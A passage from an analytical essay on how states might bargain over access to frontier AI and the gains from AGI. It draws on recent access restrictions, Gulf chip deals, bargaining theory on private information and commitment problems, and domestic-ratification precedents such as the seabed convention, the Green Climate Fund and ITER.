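The clearest recent example of selective access came from a company, Anthropic. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the first 50 or so. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries.

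New participants had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and participants shared information and good practice. By June the original group had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others relied on, and the main benefit was safer software for everyone, including Americans. This kind of benefit-sharing needs no hard bargaining, because the giver also gains when the recipient uses the gift well.

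The American order against foreign access came ten days after the expansion and applied to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. The US government thus revoked foreign access even though doing so can hurt the leader's own companies.

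Fortune (2026) reported two weeks later that the Commerce Department would let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Sobhan describes as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious use. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Foreign governments regained access because an American company made concessions to Washington, and they had no formal part in the agreement.

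Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, reported from the G7 summit in Evian that diplomats had discussed with Lutnick a scheme to exempt a limited number of trusted partners, either countries or companies, from the ban. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) describes the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The summit produced nine joint statements on other subjects, including migrant smuggling and cancer, but none on access to frontier models. France's president, Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, promised a platform where democracies would set common standards for such models, and said that ministers would meet in September to finish the work.

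The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October and discussed how to assess risks and share information about incidents. They considered a high-level group to coordinate this work but did not decide to create one, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*. None of the measures described there would guarantee anyone access to a model. The allies had asked for a capability transfer, but the talks had moved on to cooperation over safety, which requires the United States to give up much less.

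China made its own offer while the Evian summit was closing. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reported that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had invited all countries to join a global AI cooperation organisation that China was setting up. Chinese companies also provide cheap or free models. A government that joins would presumably give diplomatic support to China's preferred rules, and companies in its country might buy Chinese technology. Free weights would appeal to a country worried about being cut off from American models, though China's proposed export controls could restrict later releases.

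The United States has attached heavier conditions to chips. In May 2025 it backed a plan for a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build or finance American data centres at least as large. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment when Microsoft invested in it in 2024. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

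The Gulf states gave the most in these deals. They put money into the leader's expansion, and G42 distanced itself from Chinese suppliers. But nobody gave up a frontier AI programme, so the deals are a poor guide to how much compensation a state would need to do that.

### Payment that the leader can switch off

In the two-round example, monitored access is the leader's best choice. It costs the leader less than a cash payment and does not raise the partner's next demand. It also lets the leader watch for misuse and gives the partner a reason to keep its side of the bargain. Money has some of these advantages too. A laggard could spend it on its own AI programme, but buying the chips and training the staff would still take years, and the laggard might not be able to get the chips at all.

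Laggards dislike access for the same reasons that leaders like it. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut them off a "kill switch". The June ban lasted less than three weeks and covered two models, but a longer one could seriously damage a country whose hospitals, banks and armed forces depended on a model. According to Al Majalla, the French government feared that allies might be denied the tools they needed to protect energy, water and health networks. Rose (2026) reported in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, thought Europe needed to catch up on technology.

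Distrust makes access a more expensive payment. Suppose the partner in the example must contribute first and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the leader will then cut it off. Access would have to be worth 8 to the partner, instead of 6, to match a cash payment of 6. If the leader meant to keep its word, providing that much access would cost it 5.3 instead of 4. Access would still be cheaper than cash, but not if the partner put the chance of a cut-off above one in three. The June episode probably raised many governments' estimates of that chance, though nobody has measured by how much.

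Dependence can also weaken the laggard in later talks. If the laggard closed its own programme because it could use the leader's model, its payoff from leaving might fall from 2 to 0, and the halfway settlement in round two would fall from 6 to 5. A government that had valued access the same as cash would have asked for 1 too little. Some governments would rather go without the technology. In 2025, after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, partly to protect China's own chipmakers.

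Winter-Levy expects American allies to lobby for tiered access if AI progress speeds up, especially for their government agencies. A formal tier would be better than nothing, but the United States would still decide who belonged to it. Justen suggests escrow as a stronger safeguard for agreements in general. The parties leave something valuable with a neutral third party and lose it if they cheat. A leader could deposit its model weights, which would go to the laggard only if the leader cut off access without a cause named in the treaty. The laggard would gain no more than before by walking out, so it would have no added leverage for its next demand, but the leader would lose much of its power to cut the laggard off.

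The escrow would need a holder that both sides trusted and that could keep out the world's best hackers, and it is hard to think of one. The laggard would also need enough compute to run the model, which most American allies lack. An agreed notice period, during which the leader had to keep the service running, would be much easier to arrange, but it would not protect the laggard from a leader willing to break the agreement.

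The right payment also depends on whether the laggard can withdraw what it gives in return. The Netherlands could accept revocable access more safely than most, because ASML's customers need parts and maintenance for years after delivery, so each side could stop delivering if the other did. Taiwan is in a similar position while its factories keep shipping chips. A country that contributes land and money at the start, or shuts down its own laboratories, has much less to withhold later. Money on signing would suit that country better than access, even access nominally worth more, and a promise of payment once AGI arrived would suit it worst.

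## When states disagree about how large the gains will be and when they will come

States can fail to agree on a division that would benefit all of them because their estimates of the payoffs differ. Suppose the chip state and the partner negotiate with the leader as a bloc. The leader could actually get 60 alone and the bloc 25, so a joint project worth 100 would produce 15 more than they could get separately. But the leader thinks it could get 80 alone and refuses anything less, while the bloc will not accept less than 25. Their demands add up to 105, so they reach no agreement and lose the extra 15.

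Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, studied war as the worst failure of this kind. War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement always exists that would leave both better off than fighting. In one of Fearon's examples, two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each $20. But if each is sure it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give both that much. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might miss a settlement: they have private information and reasons to lie about it, or they cannot commit to keeping the bargain. Economists have also studied how bargaining can fail when both sides are honest but disagree.

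### Private information and bluffing

A leader knows more than anyone else about its unreleased models and how quickly it could do without foreign suppliers. Suppose the bloc knows only that the leader's solo worth is either 60, with a probability of three quarters, or 72. A deal is possible in both cases, because even 72 plus the bloc's own solo worth of 25 is less than the joint project's 100. If the bloc can make one final offer, the leader will always accept 72, which leaves the bloc with 28. An offer just over 60 leaves the bloc with almost 40 if the leader accepts and 25 if it refuses, an average of about 36. So the bloc makes the low offer, and the talks fail one time in four.

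Asking the leader does not help, because a weak leader would also claim to be worth 72. Fearon's main example of this problem is the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

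An action that would leave a bluffer worse off is more convincing. A leader that turns down 66 could probably get more than 60 alone. But turning down the offer means breaking off the talks, at least for a while, which is the loss everyone wanted to avoid. The leader could instead let the others test its best models, though that might expose secrets or weaknesses that a rival could use.

In this example, a rule that fixed the split at 72 and 28 would always produce a deal. A good rule is much harder to find when nobody is sure that a deal is worthwhile. Suppose the leader wants the chip state to promise to supply nobody else. The promise's value to the leader and its cost to the chip state each lie between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely, and each state knows only its own figure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in such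 cases no procedure can always produce a deal when one is worthwhile. The proof assumes that taking part is voluntary, that each side reports its value honestly only when that serves its interest, and that no outsider adds money.

With these numbers, even the best possible procedure produces a deal only if the promise is worth at least 5 more to the leader than it costs the chip state. That happens in 56% of the cases in which a deal would be worthwhile. Because the missed deals are the least valuable, the two states still get 84% of the possible gain. An outsider could make every worthwhile deal happen only by subsidizing each negotiation by at least 3.3, which is as much as the two states would gain on average.

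The theorem also assumes that the value of an extra dollar to each side does not depend on the outcome. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties dislike risk enough or if their wealth strongly affects what they will pay. Governments staking a large part of their future on AGI might well meet these conditions.

### Honest disagreement

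Fearon adopts a strict view of rationality, under which two people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so any disagreement must come from private information. Muhamet Yildiz, an economist at MIT, drops this assumption. In his models, each side openly and sincerely believes that its bargaining position is stronger than the other side thinks.

Ali (2006) gives a simple case with two rounds of offers. Each side is certain that it will make the last offer, which would let it take everything. If waiting a round would shrink the gain by less than half, both prefer to wait, and they settle a round late.

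Yildiz proves in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* that two sides who will stay optimistic for long enough agree at once. If the leader knows that the bloc will be just as confident in five years, it has no reason to expect a better offer by then. Two sides delay when each hopes to change the other's mind. In *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004), both sides learn from events, and each expects the events to prove it right. They settle once they have seen so much evidence that more would barely change their beliefs, which happens well before those beliefs converge. If their optimism would take 100 rounds to become negligible, they settle within the first ten.

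By this account, agreement on an AGI project is prone to delay, because every major model brings new evidence. An American government that expects the next generation of models to show how little it needs its allies has a reason to wait. So does an ally that expects the next generation to disappoint, or open-weight models to catch up. A third state adds to the problem, since Ali found that with more than two parties even lasting optimism can cause some delay.

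Optimistic parties tend to put off agreement until the last moment before a deadline. Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, show that they also wait for elections that might increase their bargaining power. A lagging state that hoped for a friendlier American president would try to keep the talks going until the next presidential election.

More evidence does not always lead people to agree. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz show that two people who start with different beliefs and see the same endless stream of evidence will end up agreeing if they are certain how to interpret it, but may never agree if they are uncertain. People are often uncertain how to interpret AI evaluations. METR (2025), which measures AI abilities, surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters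 (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) because specialists disagreed so much about what the same measurements would imply for society.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Recent forecasts of AGI differ by more than twenty years. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three of them.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
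| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that can replace the human programmers at an AI company | 2028 |
| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI better than the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 (median) |

The LEAP panel consists of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel's date is the latest of the three, even though its definition leaves out physical work and is therefore easier to meet than the one used here. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported in November that some experts thought even superintelligence might arrive in 2027.

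Disagreement about timing alone can lead states to value the same gain very differently. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a gain of 100 that arrives in 2027 is worth about 95 today, and the same gain in 2050 is worth about 31.

Experts also disagree about whether faster progress would be a gain. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development. A government that agreed with them would value a joint project for its power to halt development, and might see a larger training run as a harm.

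The accuracy of past forecasts gives some guidance on which current ones to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

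By contrast, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, reports that only one of the five predictions it had settled by September came true. The sample is tiny and limited to the most prominent public predictions, but three of the four misses were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, or join the workforce as agents by a given date. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected. The record therefore supports betting on faster progress in what AI can do, but gives much less support for expecting large early gains to divide.

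Governments have said little that would settle how large the gains from AGI will be or when they will come. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI might approach human reasoning in 2026, rather than around 2050 as officials had once expected. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 compared AI's potential to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. The British government said in January 2025 that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to Britain over a decade. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. None of the three national plans gives a date for AGI or estimates its value. If a government did publish such figures, other governments would have to allow for the possibility that it was bluffing.

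### Promises the leader could break once it had AGI

States might agree on every estimate of the gains and still fail to reach a deal, because one of them will soon be able to ignore its terms. Suppose the project's gains total 100, with 10 coming before AGI and 90 after. The bloc can get 25 by staying out now. If it joins, the leader will no longer need its chips or money once AGI exists. The bloc could then secure only 8 of the remaining 90 on its own, and the leader could be sure of the other 82.

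The leader may sincerely promise the bloc 30, but once it has AGI it could break the treaty and keep 82, so the bloc cannot count on more than 8 after that point. Even if the leader also gave it all 10 of the early gains, the bloc could count on only 18, which is less than the 25 it would get outside the project.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states the general condition. Write B for everything there is to divide and M₁(t) and M₂(t) for what each side can secure by itself at time t. If delay costs almost nothing, bargaining is certain to break down when

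M₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the growth in one side's power over a single period, and the right side is the surplus. In the example, the leader's secure payoff rises by 22, from 60 to 82, which exceeds the surplus of 15. A sudden arrival of AGI is worse for a deal than gradual progress to the same end, because a gradual shift in power lets the two sides adjust the terms as they go.

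In Fearon's and Powell's models, the side that is losing power goes to war while it still can. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to a race for superintelligence and argues that the inability to make binding promises creates a serious risk of a pre-emptive attack. Weaker allies are more likely to keep their chips, money and AI programmes out of the project than to attack.

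The leader can make the deal acceptable again by paying early from other funds. An extra 7 in cash at signing would bring its credible offer to 25. It could instead give up some of its future strength. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by transferring the sources of its power, and interprets the territorial compensation that European powers once gave one another as an example. If the leader put enough of the project's data centres on the bloc's soil to raise what the bloc could secure after AGI from 8 to 15, the bloc would again have no reason to stay out.

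States that expect to deal with one another for a long time usually find promises easier to keep. But Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, shows that a long future also makes them bargain harder over the terms, since they will live with the result for longer. Tingley concludes that when one side expects to grow stronger, the more the other side cares about the future, the more it has to lose from that shift and the more willing it is to fight now.

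### Making use of the disagreement

Disagreement can also make a deal easier. Suppose one state expects the project to yield gains of 200 and another expects 50. A 10% share is then worth 20 to the first state and 5 to the second.

| Who receives the payment | Value of a 10% share to the recipient | Cost of that share as the payer sees it | What both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pessimist | 5 | 20 | A fixed payment of 10 |
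| The optimist | 20 | 5 | The share |

A leader that expects very large gains should therefore offer cash to an ally that doubts them, while a leader that has doubts should offer an optimistic ally a share of any gains. A payment can also depend on when AGI arrives. If the chip state thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and the leader thinks there is a 20% chance, a bonus of 30 for arrival by then has an expected value of 18 to the chip state and an expected cost of 6 to the leader.

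Offers of a share of the gains can also expose some bluffs. If a chip state demands a large fixed sum on the grounds that the project will make 200, the leader can instead offer it 10% of whatever the project makes. A chip state that believed its own figure would prefer this to any fixed sum below 20.

The states in the opening example could use a bet of this kind. The treaty would give the leader 82 if an agreed test of its own models showed that it was worth 80 alone, as it claims, and 65 otherwise. The leader expects to pass and get 82, more than the 80 it thinks it is worth alone. The bloc expects the leader to fail, which would leave the bloc with 35 instead of 25. Since the leader is really worth 60 alone, it fails and gets 65, and both sides do better than they would apart. A leader that had been bluffing would also sign, because 65 is more than 60.

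In theory this can remove the delay. In Yildiz's model of bargaining over a risky asset, immediate agreement is always a possible equilibrium if the parties can write every kind of efficient contract, even when their beliefs differ. In practice one side loses the bet and may regret joining. If the leader had been right, the bloc would have ended up with 18, which is 7 less than it could have had by staying out, and it would have wanted to leave. A state that is paid a share must also trust the payer's accounts, which are easier to manipulate than a bank transfer.

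### Signing before anyone knows

States can also get around disagreement by signing early, before they know who will gain most. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that people choosing the rules of a constitution agree more easily when they cannot tell how the rules will affect them. Later writers called this a veil of uncertainty.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem gives one reason to think that signing an agreement early works. The obstacle they found arises because each side already knows its own value and can refuse to take part. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had designed procedures that always produce the efficient result without a subsidy, but a state that already knew its value might expect to lose by joining. States that signed before learning their values would not have that objection.

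The veil can also help against free-riding. In the spillover version of the example, where outsiders benefit from the project, the three states could get a total of 105 by leaving, and the project makes only 100. Suppose instead that the total from leaving will be either 105 or 91, with equal chances, depending on how easily outsiders can copy the project's work. Before the states know which, the expected total is 98, so the project can offer each member at least as much as it expects to get by leaving. If they wait and learn that the total is 105, no division can keep all of them in, and they fall back on a smaller project that makes 95 in total.

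In a 1998 model of climate treaties, Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin showed that countries may form a larger coalition if they negotiate before learning which of them will benefit most from cutting emissions. Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph found in 2008 that learning generally lowered the welfare a treaty could achieve. Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo replied in 2013 that this happens only in special cases, and that suitable transfers between countries can correct it.

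The case for signing an AGI treaty early has two weak points. First, it requires states to be unsure, and the sincere optimists in Yildiz's models are not. Much of the uncertainty has also gone already, since everyone can see that the United States has most of the compute. It remains uncertain how much AGI will be worth, when it will come, and whether chips will still be scarce when it does. Second, the treaty has to bind states after the uncertainty ends. In the example, if the states learned after signing that the total was 105, at least one of them would want to leave.

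### Staged payments, escrow and review dates

Staged payments limit what either side can lose. Suppose the leader owes the bloc 30 for chips and sites. If it pays 6 for each fifth of what the bloc delivers, neither side can gain much more than 6 by cheating at any one stage. A calendar is a poor basis for the stages because AGI might arrive early and the leader might then not make the last payments. The bloc would be safer if the leader had to make each payment before starting a larger training run. *Sharing the AI Windfall* also suggests reversible steps. China, for example, might at first halt a programme without dismantling it.

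For payments that have to wait until the gains exist, the leader could put money in escrow with a bank in a neutral country, which would release it to the bloc when the project reached AGI and return it if the project failed. The treaty could also set penalties for breaking it. But both measures work only if the leader still has something to fear from breaking the treaty. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to break almost any commitment with few consequences, and that others might refuse to deal with it as soon as they suspected this. Escrow protects the bloc only if the leader cannot coerce the bank and the money keeps its value.

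Any payment that depends on AGI also needs a test for whether AGI has been reached. Lee points out that nobody can grade the State of AI Report's prediction for 2027 without a definition. Microsoft and OpenAI had the same problem because some of Microsoft's rights were to end when OpenAI reached AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. States could copy this arrangement or tie payments to something easier to measure, such as the project's revenue.

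Review dates let states sign without agreeing on the distant future. They also lower the stakes of each negotiation, which should reduce the hard bargaining that Fearon expects from permanent terms. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, found that renegotiation also made a wider agreement possible in the climate model STACO. Without it, the best stable coalition had five of the twelve regions and achieved 46% of the possible gain. With one renegotiation after 10 or 20 years, all twelve regions joined for the first period and five stayed for the second, raising the gain to 59% of what was possible over a century. The later agreement shares its surplus only among regions that belonged to the earlier one, and a region that stays out at the start risks facing the stable coalition that is worst for it.

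The timing of a review matters more for AGI than for the climate. A review just after AGI arrives would let the leader renegotiate when it needed the others least. Laggards should want the main review to happen before AGI arrives, and a guaranteed minimum that no later review can reduce. The leader might accept a minimum more readily if it were a percentage of the gains, since a fixed sum could exceed the value of the whole project.

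## What legislatures and companies at home will accept

The three-state example treats each state as a single player. A real government must also get its deal through a legislature, and most of the AGI gains it promises to share would belong to companies.

### Which deals could pass

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. Putnam calls the set of agreements that a country's constituents would approve its win-set. Constituents can only accept or reject an agreement, because an amendment would reopen the talks with the other countries. Approval need not involve a formal vote. Unions, for example, can block a government's agreement with the International Monetary Fund by refusing to cooperate with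 the austerity programme. An AI company could block an AGI treaty in the same way.

A deal can pass only if it is in every country's win-set, the set of deals that country would approve at home. To be stable, it must be in the core, which means that no group of countries could do better by leaving and cooperating on their own. The table shows which divisions in the core are still acceptable when legislatures set a minimum share for their own countries.

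| Minimum set at home | Leader | Chip state | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 to 75 | 15 to 25 | 10 |
| Leader's legislature wants 70 | 70 to 75 | 15 to 20 | 10 |
| Chip state's parliament wants 20 | 65 to 70 | 20 to 25 | 10 |
| Leader's wants 70, chip state's wants 22 | none | none | none |
| Partner's parliament wants 12 | none | none | none |

The leader and the chip state have 90 to share, so they can meet demands of 70 and 20 but not 70 and 22. The partner's demand for 12 cannot be met whatever the other two demand, because no division in the core gives it more than 10.

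Putnam expects win-sets to be small where constituents lose little if negotiations fail, as in large, self-sufficient countries like the United States. The partner's parliament also has little to lose in the original example, since its country gets 10 with or without a deal. In the rivalry version, the partner would be left with 2 if the others went ahead without it, but legislators could overlook this and vote the deal down because they compared it with the 10 their country has today.

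### When a demanding legislature helps

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot make concessions may get a better deal. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two canal treaties with 68 votes.

Schelling also warned that this tactic can cause deadlock. Both effects appear in the rivalry version if the partner's share again falls halfway between the least it can accept and the most the others will pay.

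| Least the partner's parliament will accept | Range for the partner | Partner gets | Leader and chip state get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 6 | 94 |
| 8 | 8 to 10 | 9 | 91 |
| 12 | none | 2, outside the project | 90 |

A parliament that holds out for 8 raises its country's share by 3. One that holds out for 12 lowers it by 4.

The tactic is also less reliable when other countries face domestic constraints of their own. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, modelled two negotiators who both need approval at home. A negotiator with a tight constraint does better than if neither side were constrained, provided that the other's constraint is loose or moderate. But if the two sides lack full information, the result can be the opposite. A negotiator can also misjudge what the legislature will accept. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a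 government signs an agreement in good faith and then cannot carry it out. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, but Congress refused.

Evidence from real talks gives Schelling's argument some support. Meunier and co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the way its institutions constrain its negotiators. Koenig and Slapin (2004) found that hawkish parliaments strengthened governments negotiating over EU treaties. Governments with a hawkish parliament and moderate divisions did best, while highly divided ones did poorly.

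Putnam's example suggests that division at home can make agreement easier. Suppose the leader could offer its partners either equity or data centres on their soil, and 45% of its legislators would accept only equity, 45% only data centres, and 10% either. Each offer would then pass with 55%. If 90% accepted only equity, the data centre offer would get just 10%. But division at home also gives the other side more deals to push for.

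Elections can also prevent agreement. *In the shadow of elections* (2023) presents a model in which hawkish leaders may reject a mutually beneficial deal when voters are choosing their next leader. In extreme cases, hawks accept worse deals than doves would. One plausible reason for the refusals is that voters have less use for a tough negotiator once the negotiation is over.

### The seabed: technology that companies owned

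The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a close precedent for sharing technology that belongs to private firms. Part XI treated deep-seabed minerals as the common heritage of mankind and provided for an international authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise. A firm that wanted a mining contract had to promise to make its technology available to the Enterprise on commercial terms, and in some cases to developing countries.

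*The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* recounts that President Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982 because of objections to Part XI, which covers deep seabed mining. Other parts of the treaty had American supporters. Putnam notes that the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining.

In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted a revised deal by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994) cancels the compulsory transfer clause. Instead, the Enterprise and developing countries must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the authority may ask mining firms and their governments to help, with protection for intellectual property. The agreement also drops limits on production and ties the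 miners' payments to the rates for mining on land.

The revised deal offered the United States power as well as better terms. It reserved a seat on the authority's 36-member council for the country that had the largest economy when the Convention came into force. It also gave the five largest contributors seats on a finance committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus. The authority must take the committee's advice into account when it shares out the proceeds.

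Many other industrial countries then joined, but the United States never ratified the Convention. A Senate committee approved it in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate did not vote on it. In 2012, 34 senators opposed it, just enough to block a treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law instead.

The developing countries gave up compulsory transfer partly to secure American ratification, but the United States did not ratify. Laggards in an AGI project could avoid this by making their concessions take effect only once the leader has ratified.

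### The Green Climate Fund: money that presidents promised

The Green Climate Fund pays for projects in developing countries with voluntary contributions from governments. In 2014 President Obama pledged $3 billion over four years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Climate Finance* (2023) records payments of $500 million in March 2016 and another $500 million in January 2017, the month Obama left office. The money came from the Economic Support Fund, a flexible foreign-aid account. The first Trump administration made no payments to the fund.

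President Biden had the same difficulty with Congress. The spending law of March 2022 gave the fund no money, according to the World Resources Institute's *Biden's Budget Request*, which suggested using the flexible account again. Biden did so in 2023, contributing $1 billion, and that December he pledged another $3 billion (World Resources Institute's *United States Announces $3 Billion Pledge to Green Climate Fund* (2023)).

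In February 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled $4 billion of the $6 billion the United States had pledged to the Green Climate Fund (Mathiesen 2025, *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund*). The United States had already paid the other $2 billion. No country had rescinded a pledge to the fund before, according to Mersie (2025) in *Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing*. In January 2026 the United States left the fund and gave up its board seat (Green Climate Fund 2026).

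Other donors have also broken pledges. In May 2026 Britain's Labour government cut the country's latest pledge to the Green Climate Fund, made under a Conservative government, from £1.62 billion to £815 million (Gabbatiss, 2026, *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor*). Britain has no separate president and congress to disagree over the money, so American institutions are only part of the explanation for broken pledges.

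### ITER: a project that one legislature left and rejoined

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the EU and six countries are building in France. In 1998, Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States were designing it together when Congress, worried about cost and management, told the Department of Energy to stop taking part. That September the energy secretary signed a one-year extension, backdated to July, to finish some research (American Institute of Physics). The other partners carried on and redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much.

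On 30 January 2003, President Bush announced in *Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration* (2003) that the United States would rejoin the project. As in the spillover version of the example, a state that had left came back after others had paid to improve the project.

Congress set its conditions before the final ITER deal. A 2005 law, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), allowed an agreement only if it clearly defined the American contribution, protected the United States from cost overruns on other members' components and gave the United States full access to the data. American firms also had to make a share of the high-technology parts at least proportionate to what the country paid. This is the kind of visible constraint Schelling had in mind, though nobody can say how much worse the terms would have been without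 it.

The agreement took effect in October 2007. Two months later, Congress cut that year's planned contribution of $160 million. In 2023 prices, the project got $37 million instead of about $230 million. Members could not withdraw for the first ten years, but Congress could still withhold money.

The payments then recovered to $255 million in 2014, fell to $62 million in 2017 and rose to $280 million in 2020, all in 2023 prices. In one of the low years, the House prevailed over a less willing Senate, and the United States provided $50 million (AIP). The expected American total has risen from between $2.1 billion and $3.2 billion in 2008 to $6.5 billion, in the same prices.

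ITER has kept its American funding much better than the Green Climate Fund has. One likely reason is that much of that funding goes to American firms and laboratories. But fusion research is also less partisan than climate aid, and two cases are too few to tell which reason matters more.

### Sharing gains that companies own

A government can pay for promised foreign aid out of taxes it already collects. Most gains from AGI would first reach companies, their shareholders and their customers, so the government would have to tax, buy or regulate before it could share them with other states.

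If the full 100 from the three-state project arrived as profit in the accounts of the leader's companies, and the agreed division was 70, 20 and 10, the leader's government would owe the other two states 30. At the American federal corporate tax rate of 21%, it would collect only 21. It would need a rate of 30% to pay its partners, and 51% to keep its usual revenue as well.

The real tax base would probably be smaller. American companies can deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once, so a company that spent its profits on data centres might owe little for years. Some gains, such as cheaper medicine or a lower risk of catastrophe, would never appear as profit. A later Congress could also cut the tax, so each year's payment would depend on legislators who had not agreed to the deal.

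Buying shares avoids a new tax but may leave the government with little to give away. The US Constitution requires the US government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. If investors already expect large gains from AGI, the share price includes them, and taxpayers pay for the gains before sharing them. A government profits only if it buys early or gets the shares in return for something else. In August 2025, for example, the United States agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, most of which it had already promised.

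A government could use regulation instead of public money, by making access for allies a condition of a permit or export licence. The companies would bear the cost, and Putnam expects the groups with most at stake to have special influence over ratification. Mining firms were in this position in 1982. AI companies would have a stronger case, because their models are already valuable, whereas nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially. They might accept a condition that guaranteed them foreign customers, but not one that made them give the product away.

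The June order against Anthropic is weak evidence that Washington could make companies share, because making a company serve foreigners at a loss would be much harder than stopping it from serving them. China's government could probably direct its companies more easily, though it too has factions to satisfy. Putnam notes that approval need not be democratic, and cites the Japanese military's role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930.

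### Who would have to approve

An American president has three ways to make an international agreement. A treaty needs two thirds of the senators who vote. An agreement that Congress authorises by law, as with ITER, needs a majority in both houses, though in the Senate it usually takes 60 votes to end debate. The president can also sign some agreements alone. The choice can decide whether an agreement passes. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, which was enough for a law but not for a treaty.

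A president can make an agreement more easily without Congress, but the agreement is then less likely to last. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed in Quebec to pool work on the atomic bomb, and British scientists joined the American project. In 1946 Congress, most of whose members did not know about the agreement, passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with other countries, including Britain. Full cooperation did not resume until 1958.

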